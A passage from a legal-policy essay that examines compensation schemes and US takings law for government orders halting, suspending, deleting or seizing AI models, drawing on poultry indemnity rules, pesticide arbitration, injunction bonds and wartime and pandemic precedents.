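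Under Miceli and Segerson's main rule, these farmers would get nothing, because destroying an infected flock is plainly justified. The reason for paying them is that officials need farmers to report sick birds. A farmer is usually the first to notice them, and one who expected to lose the whole flock without compensation might keep quiet while the virus spread. The scheme covers birds that officials order destroyed, so a farmer who waits while the disease kills the flock can claim for fewer birds.

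Landowners respond to the same pressure. Miceli and Segerson describe evidence that landowners near colonies of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker tend to cut their timber early, before the law can stop them. Miceli and Segerson suggest that compensation, perhaps with conditions, can encourage owners to reveal what they know.

The poultry payments are generous, because most infected birds would soon have died anyway and were close to worthless. During the 2014–2015 outbreak, APHIS at first paid in full whether or not a farm had a plan for keeping the virus out. It spent about $200 million on these payments, out of a total cost of nearly $1 billion.

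APHIS's *Conditions for Payment of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Indemnity Claims* (2016) introduced a formula for splitting payments between a flock's owner and the contractor raising it, based on how much of the production cycle the contractor had completed. APHIS also began requiring larger farms to state that they had a biosecurity plan and were following it. These plans cover precautions like disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed. From 2018, state officials had to audit the plans at least every two years, but they reviewed only paperwork.

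Paperwork alone did not prevent repeat infections in the next outbreak. APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) puts payments from 2022 to November 2024 at $1.25 billion, including about $227 million to farms infected more than once. Of the 67 commercial farms infected more than once, 19 had been infected at least three times.

These figures suggest moral hazard but do not prove it. Wild birds were the main source of infection, so a farm beside a wetland remains exposed after it restocks. APHIS accepted that even a perfect plan can fail. However, it found that previously infected farms that volunteered for an audit had no new infection in the 180 days after they passed it and restocked, but farms that volunteer may be more careful to begin with.

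In December 2024 APHIS made payment depend on passing biosecurity inspections. A large farm that had already caught the virus had to pass one, normally in person, before restocking, or lose its right to payment for the new birds. It then had to pass a video inspection every six months until its state was free of the disease. Uninfected farms nearby, typically within 10 kilometres of an outbreak, also had to pass an inspection before adding birds. APHIS said the change would reduce the risk that farmers would neglect biosecurity because they believed the government would cover the cost.

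An AI law could impose similar conditions. A developer might qualify for payment only if independent auditors had tested its safeguards before release, and after one halt it might need a fresh audit to qualify again. But the poultry scheme can rely on laboratory tests to confirm that a bird has the virus and on market prices to value healthy chickens, and both advantages would be hard to reproduce for AI.

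Paying AI developers to report problems could also be expensive. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The maximum fine for failing to report is $2 million a day, or $730 million for a year. In the earlier example of a $5 billion halt and a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the incident for a year would have an expected cost of about $1.1 billion. The government would therefore have to pay the developer nearly $3.9 billion to make reporting the incident cheaper than hiding it. If Congress raised the penalty for concealment to $10 billion, a payment of just over $2 billion would be enough.

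### Arbitration in pesticide law

Pesticide law has a procedure for setting compensation without a full lawsuit. Manufacturers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their test data before it will approve a product. The law lets the EPA use one company's data to approve a competitor's product if the competitor offers to pay for the data. If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can take the dispute to binding arbitration.

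The pesticide maker Monsanto argued that the EPA was taking its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property and that using them might require compensation, at least for data Monsanto had submitted when the law promised secrecy. But the Court accepted the arbitration scheme and required Monsanto to use it before claiming that it had gone unpaid.

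Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, advises AI regulators to include an arbitration procedure of this kind. The article appeared on 12 June, a few hours before the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. Musser, a law student who previously researched AI and cybersecurity, argues that arbitration makes a court less likely to strike down a whole statute or to second-guess the amount of compensation in a particular case. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, which Musser attributes to the law's lack of any way to compensate them.

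That advice concerns laws that force developers to disclose secrets, and only part of it applies to halts. Courts would be less likely to strike down a federal halt law for lacking a compensation procedure, because the Tucker Act already lets owners sue the government. Speed is a better reason to use arbitration, since arbitrators who specialised in AI businesses could value a three-week interruption long before an ordinary lawsuit reached trial.

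The pesticide scheme also has an obvious payer, the competitor that benefits from the data. Rivals may gain customers during an AI halt, but they did not ask for the halt, and it would be hard to work out how much each gained.

### Bonds for court-ordered halts

Judges can also halt a business, often before they have heard all the evidence. In the federal courts, a party that wants a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case, must normally post a bond. If the other side turns out to have had a right to do what the judge forbade, it can recover its losses from the bond. It usually can't recover more than the bond's amount.

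An injunction bond makes the party that asked for the halt responsible for the cost of a mistake, up to a limit it knows in advance. The court only has to decide whether the law justified the injunction, without estimating how much harm the halt avoided.

But the federal government is exempt from posting bonds. If the Attorney General obtained a preliminary injunction against an AI developer and later lost the case, the developer would have no bond to claim against. One reason for the exemption is that the government will not run out of money, but that helps a developer only if some other law obliges the government to pay. Congress could remove the exemption for AI halts, or require the government to set money aside whenever it asked a court to order a halt.

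Two lawsuits in state courts show how bonds might work for AI. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The case moved to federal court, but a judge there sent it back in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). The motion would also bar children in the state from using ChatGPT. The court does not appear to have ruled on it.

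Florida's rules let a judge waive the bond when the state asks for an injunction, so OpenAI might recover nothing even if the order proved wrong. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion also argues that OpenAI and Altman have endorsed outside restraint and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". A company that had actually asked for a halt could hardly demand payment for it, but supporting a general slowdown is different from agreeing to stop alone while competitors carry on.

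On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, such as computer systems. By the next day no court had ruled and no company had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

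California normally requires private plaintiffs to post a bond to get an injunction before trial. At the rate FutureSearch forecast, one month of revenue for Anthropic, one of the five defendants, would be nearly $8 billion. The nonprofits could not post a bond near that size. A judge could set a much smaller one so that they could proceed, but the companies would then recover very little if the halt turned out to be a mistake. Bonds therefore work better for disputes between parties of similar wealth than for an attempt to stop an industry.

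### What a halt statute would need to specify

A statute promising compensation would have to specify which halts qualify. Miceli and Segerson would pay for unjustified halts, while the poultry scheme pays for justified ones to encourage reporting. Congress could do both, paying in full when a reviewing body found a halt unjustified and paying a smaller amount when a developer had promptly reported a real danger.

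The statute would also need a formula for the amount, which could be based on lost profits, the cost of the training run, or the salaries and computing bills that the developer still had to pay during the halt. Salaries and bills are easier to check than lost profits, which depend on sales forecasts. The poultry rules share money with contractors, which raises the question of whether customers that had built products on a halted model should receive anything.

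A ceiling on payments would protect taxpayers from enormous claims, but a low ceiling would do little to restrain officials. If the government never had to pay more than $100 million, officials who cared only about what the government paid would halt the $1.6 billion model to avoid $200 million of harm. Congress also could not use a ceiling to reduce what the Constitution requires. If a court found that a halt was a taking, the developer could still sue for the rest.

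The AI Kill Switch Act offers a starting point for judging fault. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, when setting a fine, to consider how culpable the company was, whether it had tried in good faith to comply, and whether it had disclosed the violation voluntarily. The same factors could reduce or cancel a compensation payment. Auditors would need to record the developer's precautions before any halt, because afterwards everyone involved would have a reason to describe them differently.

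Deadlines would matter most to young companies. The statute could give the developer and the government 90 days to agree on an amount before going to arbitration, as pesticide law does for competing companies. It could also provide interim payments during a long halt, which the developer would return if the halt proved justified.

Finally, Congress would have to choose who pays. Charging the agency that ordered the halt would restrain its officials most. But the AI Kill Switch Act would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose yearly budget is only a few billion dollars, so a single large award could cripple the agency. The agency might pay a fixed share and the Treasury the rest. Alternatively, large developers could pay into a common fund, with higher contributions from those that did badly in safety audits. That would spare taxpayers, but it would make careful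 developers pay for officials' mistakes about their rivals.

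## Whether an order to stop counts as a taking

Congress has not adopted any of these payment rules, so a developer ordered to stop today would have to argue that the order was a taking. The natural starting point is the wartime gold mine case, read alongside an earlier decision about a coal mine.

### A coal mine and the gold mines

In spring 1943 American coal miners were threatening a nationwide strike. On 1 May the government took possession of most of the country's coal mines, including one owned by the Pewee Coal Company, to keep them working. Mine managers had to agree to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!". The government kept control until 12 October.

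The mine lost $36,128.96 during those months, and Pewee sued. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), all nine justices agreed that there had been a taking. Justice Black noted that the government had taken control with public ceremony, and he refused to treat the seizure as a sham.

The justices split over who should bear the mine's losses. Black and three others thought that whoever runs a business gets its profits and bears its losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Justice Stanley Reed would have charged the government only for losses it had caused, such as the cost of a wage rise it had ordered. These five justices upheld an award of $2,241.26, mostly for that wage rise. The other four would have awarded nothing, because Pewee had not shown that the government cost it any money.

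In 1942, mines producing copper and other essential metals were short of skilled workers, and the only reserve of such workers was in the gold mines. On 8 October, the War Production Board, which controlled industrial supplies, ordered nonessential gold mines to shut within 60 days. Owners could do only enough work to keep the buildings, machinery and tunnels in repair. The board exempted small mines and left owners in possession of their property. It revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

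Six mining companies won in the Court of Claims. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled that it owed nothing. Justice Harold Burton, one of the four justices who would have paid Pewee nothing, wrote the majority opinion. He stressed that the government had never occupied or used the mines. It had temporarily restricted a wasteful use of scarce workers and equipment, he reasoned, and the owners' losses were incidental to that lawful regulation.

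The owners had argued that the order was arbitrary. According to its preamble, the aim was to save scarce materials, but earlier orders had already stopped gold mines from buying new equipment. The owners said the board really wanted their miners, whom it had no power to transfer. Burton replied that the board could take the labour shortage into account, and that it had left the miners free to choose their next jobs. He conceded that disappointingly few went to the other mines.

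Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, writing that this was the only wartime order that by its terms made a lawful and productive industry shut down at severe cost. Because a gold mine has no other profitable use, the owners had lost all benefit from their property, and the government had got everything it wanted from them by closing the mines and putting the miners out of work. Harlan thought it absurd for compensation to depend on whether officials had planted a flag at the entrance. Justice Felix Frankfurter also dissented, but only because he wanted the Court of Claims to decide first whether a 1952 statute already entitled the owners to payment.

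Harlan was right that the results look odd together. Pewee received compensation even though its managers kept the mine running, while the gold mine owners received none after producing nothing for more than two and a half years.

### Which mine a halted developer resembles

An ordinary halt order looks much more like the closing of the gold mines. The developer keeps its chips and its model, and officials neither run the business nor acquire anything they can use. Harlan would have answered that switching off the model gives officials exactly what they want, but his view lost in *Central Eureka*, which remains the closest Supreme Court precedent for an order to stop work.

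The developer's case is weaker than the mine owners' in one way. Officials who halt an AI model usually believe that running it could hurt people, which is the traditional reason for restricting property without paying the owner. The government closed the gold mines only so that the workers could do something more useful.

On the other hand, the mine owners lost their income during a war in which almost everyone had to make sacrifices, and the order covered all but the smallest firms in their industry. A halt order may stop a single company in peacetime while its competitors keep selling similar models. A court that gave weight to the *Armstrong* principle could treat that difference as important.

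Officials could also turn a halt into something closer to the seizure of Pewee's mine by running part of the business themselves. They might, for example, station staff in a developer's data centre, tell its engineers to take instructions from a federal agency and use its chips for the agency's own research.

Even a brief physical intrusion can be a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking, without weighing how much the farmers had lost. The Court exempted reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit, so occasional visits by AI safety inspectors would be easier to defend than a permanent government presence.

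### What property a developer holds

A developer cannot claim compensation for a taking unless it owned what it lost. Its chips and buildings are clearly property, and so is a lease on a data centre, but the model is harder to classify.

The best argument is that a model's weights are a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court noted that companies can sell trade secrets or place them in a trust, as they can with other property. The most important right in a trade secret is the right to keep other people out, and the owner loses the property once the secret becomes public. Closely guarded weights probably qualify, because a rival that obtained them could run the model without paying for its training. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has a trade secret in them, and whether copyright protects weights is unsettled.

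*Monsanto* also limits what developers can expect after they share secrets with officials. The company could claim only for data it had submitted under a legal promise of secrecy, so a developer should find out what the law promises before giving its model to government testers.

Trade secret law would help a developer most if officials published its weights or gave them to a competitor. It would help less against a halt order, which discloses nothing.

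A halted developer loses income, and the Supreme Court remarked in 1999 that a business's assets are property but the activity of making a profit is not. The Federal Circuit took a similar approach in 2004, in a case about a large trawler with permits to fish for mackerel and herring in the Atlantic. Congress had cancelled the permits through a law whose size limits affected no other ship. The trial court awarded the owner about $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed because owning a ship had never included a right to fish in federal waters.

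No American company needs a federal licence to run an AI model in the United States, so a developer can argue that running the model is part of owning it. If Congress created a licensing system, future developers would be in a position more like that of the trawler's owner, because their right to operate would come from a permit that officials could withdraw under whatever conditions the statute set.

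Customers are less likely to succeed than developers. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a buyer called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June 2026 halt as a customer of Anthropic, would have faced this precedent if it had asked for money.

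### Total losses, partial losses and temporary bans

If the government restricts property without taking possession, courts first ask whether the owner has lost all economic use of it. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, and two years later the state banned building there. The trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such a total loss is a taking, no matter how good the government's reasons are, unless established property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

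Lucas's rule may not protect an AI model. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, contrasted land with personal, or movable, property. He wrote that governments have long controlled commerce closely, so owners should know that a new regulation might make their goods worthless, at least if the goods' only economic use is to be sold or made for sale. Developers sell access to a model instead of the model itself, and a court could treat models differently for that reason. But Scalia's reasoning readily applies to a product as new and potentially dangerous as advanced AI.

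Most owners lose less than everything, and courts then use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal, but the city had made the station a protected landmark and refused permission. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

- how much the restriction cost the owner
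- how far it interfered with the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action, including whether it resembled a physical invasion or a general programme for the common good

Penn Central lost, partly because it could still run the station profitably, as it always had, and could transfer some of its unused building rights to other sites nearby. The Court also refused to treat the airspace above the station as a separate property that the city had taken completely. Justice William Rehnquist wrote in dissent that zoning normally restricts all the neighbours and benefits them in return, whereas the landmark law placed a multimillion-dollar cost on very few owners. An AI developer could make the same objection if it were the only one ordered to stop.

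The refusal to split up the property could by itself decide an AI developer's claim. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, $40 billion of it from one model, and officials suspend that model for 18 days. The developer has lost everything if a court considers only the model during those days, but only about 2% if the court considers the company's income for the year. The Federal Circuit said in 2011 that it knew of no case in which a court had found a regulatory taking where the property lost less than half its value.

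Temporary bans raise the same problem with time. A planning agency stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months in the early 1980s while it worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land for that period was a taking under *Lucas*. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. He wrote that courts should apply the *Penn Central* factors and count the length of the delay among them, and that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

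Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, dissented again. Further restrictions had kept the owners from building for almost six years in all, while the "permanent" ban in Lucas's case had lasted only about two years before the state relaxed it. He thought the ruling let a government avoid paying just by calling a ban temporary.

Stevens's argument is weaker for AI than for land. A lakeside plot will still be there after three years and may be worth more, but a leading AI model can be out of date within months and might by then be worth almost nothing. A developer under a long but formally temporary order would have a good reason to ask for the *Lucas* rule, although no court has yet accepted that argument for an AI model.

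### Four ways of stopping an AI system

Officials might pause a training run, suspend a finished model, order its deletion or seize the data centre that runs it. The table shows where courts would probably begin their analysis of each action.

| Measure | Does the government take possession? | Does the owner lose all economic use? | Likely starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused training run | No | No, if the chips can do other work | *Penn Central*, including the length of the delay |
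| Suspended deployment | No | Usually not, if the developer can still use the model internally | *Penn Central* |
| Ordered deletion of the weights | No, if the developer deletes them itself | Yes, for that model | *Lucas*, if it covers this kind of property |
| Seizure of a data centre | Yes | Courts need not ask | A physical taking, as in *Pewee Coal* |

A developer whose training run is paused has the weakest of these claims. It loses mostly time, because it can save the partly trained model, continue later, and use the chips in the meantime to serve customers or train something else. The loss would be larger if the pause were very long, or if it covered all large training runs and left specialised chips mostly idle. That would help the developer on the first *Penn Central* factor, economic impact. However, an industry-wide rule looks less like singling out one owner, which would hurt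 the developer on the third factor, the character of the government's action.

Suspending a deployed model causes a more obvious loss because the model was already earning money. Rose Acre Farms, an Indiana egg producer, was in a similar position around 1990, when federal rules stopped farms linked to salmonella outbreaks from selling their eggs fresh. For about two years it had to sell hundreds of millions of eggs to processors at lower prices. In 2009 the Federal Circuit applied the *Penn Central* factors and found no taking, partly because the loss was not severe enough and the rules protected public health.

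A developer that could earn nothing from a suspended model would have a stronger argument about the size of its loss than Rose Acre, which could still sell its eggs, especially if the order lasted for months. The developer could further strengthen its claim by showing that its model was no more dangerous than others on the market, because the court in Rose Acre gave so much weight to the health purpose of the egg restrictions.

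Deletion permanently destroys the model, so the developer could not recover its value when the emergency ended. But the government has ordered owners to destroy property without compensating them. In the 1910s and 1920s, Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to apple trees. The cedars did their owners no harm, but apples were a major industry in the state. The Supreme Court held in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) that Virginia could sacrifice one kind of property to save another, and the owners got nothing for the value of their trees.

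In a more recent example, a 2018 federal rule required owners to destroy or surrender bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The Federal Circuit refused compensation in 2021, reasoning that Congress had banned machine guns long before and had let an agency interpret the ban, so nobody had a secure right to keep a bump stock. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that the ban did not cover bump stocks. An AI developer would have a stronger claim to compensation than those owners if no earlier statute restricted its model.

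The Federal Trade Commission has also made companies delete AI models built from data that it said they had obtained or kept improperly. In a 2021 settlement, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models. Because deletion in these cases was a remedy for wrongdoing, they are little guide to how a developer that broke no law would be treated.

An owner's claim is strongest when the government seizes the data centre. If the government ran the centre for its own purposes, it would normally owe compensation, even if it did so for only a few weeks. If the developer rents the building, both the landlord and the developer may have a claim. Compensation is less certain if officials seized the centre only to turn it off, because the government would argue that it was preventing harm and had no use for the equipment.

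### Businesses closed during the pandemic

The Covid-19 closures of 2020 tested many of these arguments on businesses that had done nothing wrong. Pennsylvania's governor closed most physical premises that he did not consider essential to sustaining life. A political campaign committee, a golf course and several others challenged the order. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) and, relying on *Tahoe-Sierra*, found no taking because the challengers had lost the use of their premises only temporarily and for an urgent public purpose.

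In Columbus, Mississippi, the Golden Glow tanning salon had to close for several weeks while some other shops stayed open. It argued that a salon that cannot admit customers has no economic use. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in 2022. The closure was temporary, so the total-loss rule did not apply, and the emergency counted heavily against the salon under *Penn Central*.

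These decisions weaken the compensation claim of a developer whose model officials suspend for a few weeks. Courts accepted that officials could close salons because of a general risk, even though the danger from any one salon was real but small, and nobody had to prove that a particular salon had infected a customer. But the pandemic orders covered whole categories of business, and judges could see the epidemic for themselves, so officials who halted a single AI model on secret evidence would be asking judges to trust them more.

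Landlords did better against the federal moratorium on evictions, which stopped them from removing many tenants who had not paid their rent. In *Darby Development Company v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit allowed their claim to proceed as a physical taking, because the order forced them to let people stay in their buildings. As with the wartime mines, the difference lies in possession, since the landlords had to let others occupy their property while the salon's owner only had to close.

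### Destroying property to avert a disaster

Even if a developer shows that officials took its property, the government may rely on necessity, the doctrine that it can destroy property without payment to avert an imminent public disaster. The leading case began in Manila in December 1941, where American oil companies owned storage terminals. The US Army sent the companies letters requisitioning the terminals, wired the terminals with explosives and destroyed them on 31 December, as Japanese troops were entering the city.

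The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. Chief Justice Vinson (1952) upheld the refusal in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc*. The companies cited older cases in which the Army had paid for equipment it requisitioned. Vinson held that those cases were different because the Army had wanted to use the equipment, whereas it wanted only to keep the terminals out of enemy hands. He relied on the old rule that officials may pull down a few buildings to stop a fire from burning a whole town, and on a 1909 decision denying payment for a factory in Cuba that American soldiers destroyed because they thought it harboured a contagious disease.

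Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Black. He agreed that the Army was entitled to destroy the terminals, but thought the public should pay when the government sacrifices one owner's property to win a war. His reasoning might not help an AI developer, because he emphasised that the terminals were not a public nuisance, and officials who ordered a model deleted would probably say that the model was dangerous.

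*Caltex* also differs from an AI shutdown in a way that favours developers. The terminals were about to fall to the enemy, so the companies would have lost them whatever the Army did. Likewise, a house in the path of a great fire would usually have burned anyway. But if officials delete an AI model as a precaution, its owner loses something it could otherwise have gone on selling.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, drew attention to this difference in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024). In July 2020 an armed fugitive hid in Vicki Baker's house in Texas. He released the teenage girl he had kidnapped but refused to come out. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open its doors and flattened a fence with an armoured vehicle. Baker had done nothing wrong, and her insurer would not cover damage by the police. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000.

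The Fifth Circuit overturned the award. It held that the city owes no compensation when police destruction is "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people, but it declined to exempt all police destruction. Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly, so Baker lost. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Sotomayor observed that destroying the house had been "necessary, but not inevitable", and that the Court had never decided whether the *Caltex* rule covers such destruction. She wrote that the city would certainly have had to pay if it had demolished the house to build a park.

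### A split among the appeals courts

The federal appeals courts agree on little except that owners like Baker usually lose. Their main approaches are:

| Court | Approach to property damaged under the police power |
|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | No payment if the damage was objectively necessary in an active emergency |
| Ninth Circuit | No general exemption, but no payment for necessary police action |
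| Seventh and Federal Circuits | The Takings Clause does not apply when the government uses a power other than eminent domain, its power to acquire property for public use |
| Sixth Circuit | No taking in a lawful arrest, because the owners found no history or precedent for one |
| Fourth Circuit | Using the police power does not by itself exempt the government |

The Ninth Circuit's case began when a fugitive barricaded himself in Carlos Pena's printing shop in Los Angeles. *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (Bennett and Friedland, 2025) describes a thirteen-hour standoff that ended with officers firing dozens of tear gas canisters. Pena put his losses at about $60,000. When he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, the city's lawyers argued that there was no real conflict to resolve because every appeals court agreed that reasonable police damage is not a taking (Feldstein Soto, Mills and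 colleagues, 2026, *Brief in Opposition to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). A post on a takings law blog, *Here's the latest in a case we've been following with keen interest*, had also remarked that the courts differed in their reasoning but not in their results.

Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court declined on 19 October 2026 to hear Pena's case and two similar ones. In one, police had filled an Indiana woman's home with tear gas while looking for a man who had never been there. The other concerned drivers in Chicago, where the city had impounded one man's car over about $524 in unpaid parking tickets and sold it for scrap.

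Sotomayor and Gorsuch also issued a joint statement in the Chicago case. They agreed that the lower courts should consider the problem further, but doubted that a government could avoid paying compensation merely by invoking its law enforcement authority. Root (2026), in *Gorsuch and Sotomayor Unite in Another Civil Liberties Case*, quotes their warning against a "talismanic invocation" of that authority where a government appropriates property for its own use or to collect a debt. The warning would help the owner of a seized data centre more than a developer that officials had only ordered to stop.

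In *The Occasional Left-Right Sotomayor-Gorsuch Alliance on Liberty-Related Cert. Opinions*, Volokh (2026) counts nine joint opinions by Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch when the Court refused review, including those in the Baker and Chicago cases. Those two statements show that justices with very different views share the concern, but no other justice signed either one, and the Court needs four votes to hear a case. For now, each appeals court's rule stays in place.

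The Federal Circuit's rule matters most for AI because that court hears appeals in large money claims against the United States. The rule comes from a 2008 case in which an innocent company received no compensation after prosecutors seized its drugs as evidence against somebody else and kept them until they expired.

The 2008 rule, read literally, would defeat almost every halted developer's claim, because officials would be using a power to prevent harm and not eminent domain. But the Federal Circuit does not always read it that way. In 2009 it weighed the egg producer's claim under *Penn Central*, although the salmonella rules were plainly a public health measure. A developer would argue that its claim is like the egg producer's because a halt is a restriction on business, while the government would say that an emergency halt is more like the drug seizure.

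### Emergency flood control that the government had to pay for

The emergency did not spare the government from liability after Hurricane Harvey struck Houston in August 2017. The Army Corps of Engineers had built two dams west of the city in the 1940s, Addicks and Barker, to protect it from floods. The Corps did not buy all the land that the reservoirs would cover when full, and developers later built houses on some of what it had not bought. During the storm, water held back by the dams spread beyond the government's land and flooded thousands of properties upstream.

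The government argued that it had used its police power in an emergency and that the storm, not the Corps, had caused the flooding. The trial judge rejected both arguments in 2019. He found that officials had decided many years before Harvey, when they designed and maintained the dams, that a severe enough storm would flood private land, so they did not have to make a new choice during the hurricane about who should bear the loss. In *Ablan v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the owners' right to compensation.

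*Ablan* shows that the government may still have to pay people whose property it uses to save a city. In that case, however, water physically covered the owners' land, and the government in effect used the land as part of its reservoirs. A halt order does not use anyone's property in that way. The decision would be more useful to a company whose data centre a government plan had listed for takeover in a crisis, because officials would have chosen long beforehand which owner would bear the loss.

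### Taking shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 plan for the government to take stakes in AI companies raises a much simpler takings problem than a halt. The companies would keep training and selling their models, but the government would own part of them. If a law made shareholders hand over existing shares for nothing, they could rely on the Supreme Court's decision about raisin growers, who won because the government acquired title to part of their crop.

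Supporters of public ownership have ways to avoid this problem. Congress could pay for the shares, though at 2026 valuations of AI companies, even a modest stake in each would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It could also tax the companies and let them pay in shares. Courts do not treat ordinary taxes as takings, but they would have to decide whether a charge on a few named companies, payable in shares, was really a tax.

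If the law made companies issue new shares instead, the AIG appeal suggests the claim would belong to each company. The companies would have an easier case than a developer under a halt order, because they could point to a specific asset the government had acquired.

Officials could bargain with a firm instead of compelling it. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the US government a stake of about a tenth in the company, mostly in return for grants that Congress had already funded. An AI company that needed permission to switch a model back on might agree to a similar deal, but it would have far less freedom to refuse than Intel had.

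## What a firm can recover when the order was unlawful or accepted

An AI company that gave officials shares to get its model back on the market would later have to explain why it had agreed. If a company obeyed an illegal order, American law might give it no claim for money.

### An unlawful order may fit neither claim

Suppose officials halt a model for two months, costing its developer $3 billion, and a court then decides that the statute they relied on did not allow the order.

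The developer could claim a taking, but a taking requires authorised action, and the government can reply that an illegal order was never authorised. The developer could instead claim an illegal exaction, which depends on a lack of authority, but it would have to show that the government obtained money or property. The government gained neither by having the model switched off. If the order had been lawful, the developer could at least have argued that it was a taking.

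Part of an order might still be an exaction. If officials unlawfully made the developer pay for safety tests that an agency should have carried out at its own expense, the developer would resemble the airlines that had to pay for asylum seekers' hotels. It could recover the cost of the tests but not its lost sales.

The rule that a taking must be authorised protects Congress's control over public money. In a 1910 Supreme Court case, a federal agency had rented all of a building except the basement, then used the basement anyway. The owners could not recover more than the agreed rent because Congress had capped it and called it full compensation. In 1920 the Court held that the government owed nothing for the period when an army general occupied a company's land without approval, because Congress had given only the Secretary of War the power to take it.

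The Supreme Court's earlier decisions on unlawful takings helped the steel companies in 1952, after President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A court may refuse an injunction if money would be an adequate remedy, but those decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully. The Court cited that doubt as one reason to decide at once whether the seizure was legal, and it upheld an order ending the seizure.

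### The landlords' case

The pandemic ban on evictions tested the authorisation rule on a much larger scale. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed the ban in September 2020 under a 1944 law on communicable diseases. The ban ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court let a ruling against it take effect and called it "virtually certain" that the CDC had exceeded its authority.

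Landlords then wanted compensation for a taking. The government had spent months defending the ban as lawful, but now argued that it owed nothing because the ban had been unauthorised. The Court of Federal Claims agreed and dismissed the case in 2022.

The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, assumed that the CDC had exceeded its statutory powers but held that the ban could still be "authorized" for takings purposes. She wrote that, on the government's view, officials could occupy private property, spend months resisting the owner's attempts to remove them, and then refuse to pay because they should never have been there.

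Under her test, an unlawful act is normally authorised if officials were performing their usual duties and trying in good faith to carry out a statute. It is normally unauthorised if they acted outside those duties or defied an explicit prohibition or some other clear sign of what Congress wanted. The CDC's job was to stop disease from spreading between states, and several judges had accepted its reading of the law. Congress had also extended the ban by a month.

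Judge Timothy Dyk dissented. He thought an agency could act with authority even if it broke some other law or got the facts wrong, but not if it exceeded the statute that gave it power. He also objected that these landlords had never sought an injunction. They had waited nearly a year, while their losses grew, and then sued for money.

His historical argument is substantial, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly described authorisation as coming from Congress. But his suggested remedy would not have worked well for the landlords, because others did sue promptly and the ban stayed in force for most of a year while the government fought them.

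The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case in June 2025, with three of the ten participating judges dissenting. In a separate opinion attached to that order, *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 2025), Judge Raymond Chen defended the result but thought both readings of "authorized" were reasonable and wanted the Supreme Court to choose between them. The government obtained two extensions of its deadline to seek Supreme Court review, then let the last one pass on 3 November 2025, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an account from a landlords' trade association that had backed the suit.

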